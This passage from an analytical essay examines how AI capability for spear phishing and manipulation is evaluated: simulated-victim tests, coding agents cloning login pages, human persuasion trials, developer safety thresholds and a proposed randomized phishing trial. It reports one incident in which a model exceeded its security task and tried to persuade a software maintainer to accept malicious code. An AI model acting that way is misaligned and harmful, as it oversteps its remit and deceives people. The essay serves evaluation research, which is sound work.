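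Refusals are still useful. They may deter a criminal who has no other tool, and a company has better evidence of fraud when it sees one account request hundreds of similar letters than when it sees a single letter. But refusals don't show how capable a model is. The leading models' safeguards held in the simulated romance scams of *Cheap Date?*, which leaves unknown how well those models would deceive people if the safeguards failed.

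### Meta's simulated victims

To measure ability separately, Meta tested versions of its Llama 3 models that it had not trained to refuse. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, describe the test, which has three steps:

1. A language model invents a victim, including their job, interests, location and cultural background.
2. Another model plays this victim in a conversation with the model under test, which tries to build rapport and then get the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment.
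3. A judge model scores how persuasive the attacker was and whether it achieved its goal.

Wan and colleagues ran 250 of these conversations for each of five models. Four people also rated a sample of ten per model on a scale from 1 (repetitive and unconvincing) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had produced each conversation. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help scale up "moderately convincing" spear phishing but was unlikely to add to the risk from models already available.

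The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell in proportion. That supports using the judge to compare models, but not to estimate how often an attack would work. Adding one point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The human raters also assessed the attacker's skill from a transcript, and nobody checked whether a person in the victim's place would have opened the attachment.

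*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, reports that the judge counted 24 per cent of attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, but only 14 per cent of those by the 405-billion-parameter model. If each figure comes from 250 conversations, the confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 17 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The larger model may have been worse at deception, or the simulated victim may have reacted to something a person would have ignored, but a test without people can't distinguish between these explanations.

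Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real ones. A model playing a victim reads every message and is never in a hurry, whereas real phishing often succeeds because the recipient isn't paying much attention. A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates of manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones.

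The test also had no human attackers, so it can't show whether any of the models was better than a person at the same task.

### Forty coding agents copy a website

Attackers usually steal passwords on a web page rather than in an email, so Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested whether AI could build the page. They asked 40 coding agents, which are models that can create files and run programs, to copy a real website from a picture of it. They gave each agent five versions of the request, then checked whether each site ran without errors and compared a screenshot of it with the original, pixel by pixel.

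At least 21 of the agents produced a working site at least once, and at least nine did so in all five attempts. With so few attempts, an agent that succeeded every time could still have a true success rate of only about 50 per cent.

The similarity scores are relative, with the closest copy set to 100 per cent and the least similar to 0. Four of OpenAI's models scored between 54 and 100 per cent, and no other model scored above 31. GPT-5-Codex scored highest but produced a working site in only two of its five attempts. Comparing pixels is also a crude way to judge what a person would notice, since a convincing copy with everything shifted slightly down the page could score badly.

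Agents could fail for several reasons. All the Llama models scored zero because their code didn't run. Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 also scored zero, which Malloy and Tegawende attribute to refusal in their results section, although they state in their methods section that no model refused. Some other agents may have failed because they worked poorly with the programming tool, which had only the GPT, Claude and Gemini models built in. Malloy and Tegawende also say that many of the broken sites needed only small changes, so a criminal with a little programming skill could have got more out of these agents than the scores suggest.

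The study shows that many agents could do this task in early 2026. It doesn't measure uplift, because criminals can already buy ready-made copies of popular login pages, and no people saw the sites. A close copy may not be necessary. In the 2005 experiment at Indiana University, most students who got a message that seemed to come from a friend entered their password on a site that plainly did not belong to the university.

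### What trials with people add

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine trials with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side of a question about public policy, investment or health. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side and, for some participants, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Participants could then act on their views, for example by giving part of their payment to a charity that, unknown to them, did not exist.

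In the public policy trials, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was told to use them and 8.8 per cent when it was not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or agreed to sign a petition. This is a good reason to distrust tests that score only the text, because a judge model that counted manipulative phrases would have rated the first version as far more dangerous, even though the trials did not show that it was more effective.

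The results in India also usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a developer that tests a model only on Americans may get a poor estimate of its effect elsewhere.

These trials were not about phishing. The model had a hidden aim but no false identity, and the trials compared it with cards, not with a human persuader. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

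The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. But changing someone's view is a different task from getting them to click, because a bursar may open an invoice out of habit without weighing an argument. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that AI's lead probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory, and that researchers understand its persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking.

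AISI also reports that during its testing in the summer of 2026, a model that was supposed to solve a security challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. This is evidence that a model may attempt social engineering without being asked, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about persuasion. It finds that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments, but that there is little systematic evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world. It judges AI "very likely" to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing attacks, because models can clearly do the tasks involved and several sources report criminals using them. That is a reasonable judgement about the number of attacks, but it doesn't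 imply that each attack succeeds more often.

### Developers' thresholds

Some developers have committed to adding safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Google DeepMind (2025) added such a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, leading to additional harm "at severe scale". Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, so the level is a threshold for uplift. Google calls the level exploratory and does not say what success rate would meet it.

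It is also unclear how much ordinary fraud would count as severe harm. One emptied school account would not on Google's scale, but making a million such frauds slightly more successful might. To decide whether a model causes severe harm, Google would need an estimate of the model's effect on each fraud, which existing tests don't provide.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tie safeguards to a model's level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases involving biological and chemical weapons, in which both companies added protections because they could not rule out that a model had become dangerous. The same rule would be of little use for phishing, because nobody could have ruled out in 2023 that GPT-4 would help a fraudster, and every capable model since then would have triggered the safeguards.

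Meta based its conclusion about Llama 3 on a comparison with other available models. Google also considers what rival models can already do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. This is a sensible way to judge the effect of one release, but if each new model is only slightly better than its rivals, every one can pass while the total danger keeps growing. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline of people working without AI would reveal that growth.

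A threshold based on such a baseline could be simple. For example, a developer might add safeguards if novices using the model obtained twice as many passwords from consenting targets as novices without it.

### The trial that is missing

Wan and colleagues at Meta tested whether AI helps people hack. They gave 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, an hour on a hacking exercise without AI and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3. Novices completed 22 per cent more stages with AI and experts 6 per cent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone worked without AI first, so any improvement could have come from practice. Assigning people at random to work with or without AI would have avoided this problem.

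A phishing version could work as follows:

- **Writers.** Researchers recruit novices and phishing experts, and randomly assign half of each to use AI. The others work on supervised computers without it. A further set of messages comes from the AI alone.
- **Task.** Every writer gets the same kind of profile for each of 20 targets and ten minutes per message. In a second session, writers start with only a name and an employer and reach as many people as they can, which measures the uplift from faster research and writing.
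- **Targets.** Adults agree to receive simulated phishing at some point over several months. Each gets one message, from an invented sender, and researchers assign targets to writers at random.
- **Outcomes.** The researchers record clicks, replies and reports. They also record whether targets enter a password made up for the study, or send away part of a small sum that the study has given them and later restores.

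The number of writers matters more than in earlier studies, because uplift concerns people and people differ in skill. Suppose 10 per cent of messages written without AI lead to a compromise and 15 per cent of those written with it. If writers' true success rates have a standard deviation σ, and each writer sends m messages to different people, the number of writers needed per group is approximately

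n = 7.84 × [2σ² + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/m] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points and each writer sends 20 messages, the trial needs about 50 writers per group, or 200 writers and 4,000 targets across the four groups. If each writer sent 100 messages, 23 writers per group would be enough, but the trial would need more than twice as many targets. With fewer than about 16 writers per group, no number of messages would be enough. Testing whether novices gain 5 points more than experts would take about 100 writers in each of the four groups, or 400 in all.

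Google DeepMind and AISI have both recruited far more than 4,000 participants, so finding targets should be easier than finding 100 phishing experts. The trial also needs developers' cooperation, because if the model refused some requests, researchers couldn't tell the limits of its ability from the effects of its safeguards. Meta and Anthropic already use versions without refusal training in their own tests, but they would have good reason to control them closely.

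Consent creates a more basic problem. Researchers have to tell people enough for them to properly agree to the test, but people who know exactly what is coming will be on their guard. A long and vague waiting period makes people less guarded, but it also means they know less about what they are agreeing to. Employers can run simulated campaigns without asking each person, but they might punish staff who fail, so researchers would have to withhold individual results from employers. Two of the three organisations that agreed to IBM's test withdrew once they had seen the emails.

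The trial would also create risks for other people. The profiles contain personal information, the novices would be practising fraud, and the most successful messages would be useful to criminals. The researchers could reduce these risks by deleting the profiles afterwards, screening the writers and publishing success rates without the messages. They could not ethically let anyone lose real money, so even a good trial could not measure financial losses, the outcome that matters most.

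Phishing is much easier to study safely than biological weapons, for which researchers have to substitute harmless laboratory tasks that may be quite unlike the real ones. A simulated phishing email can be identical to a real one except for what happens after the click.

Researchers would need to repeat the trial for each generation of models, and quickly, since some results in this field have taken more than a year to appear in a journal. Each round should include the previous round's model. If recipients had become warier since the last round, both models' success rates would fall, but researchers could still measure how much better the new model was.
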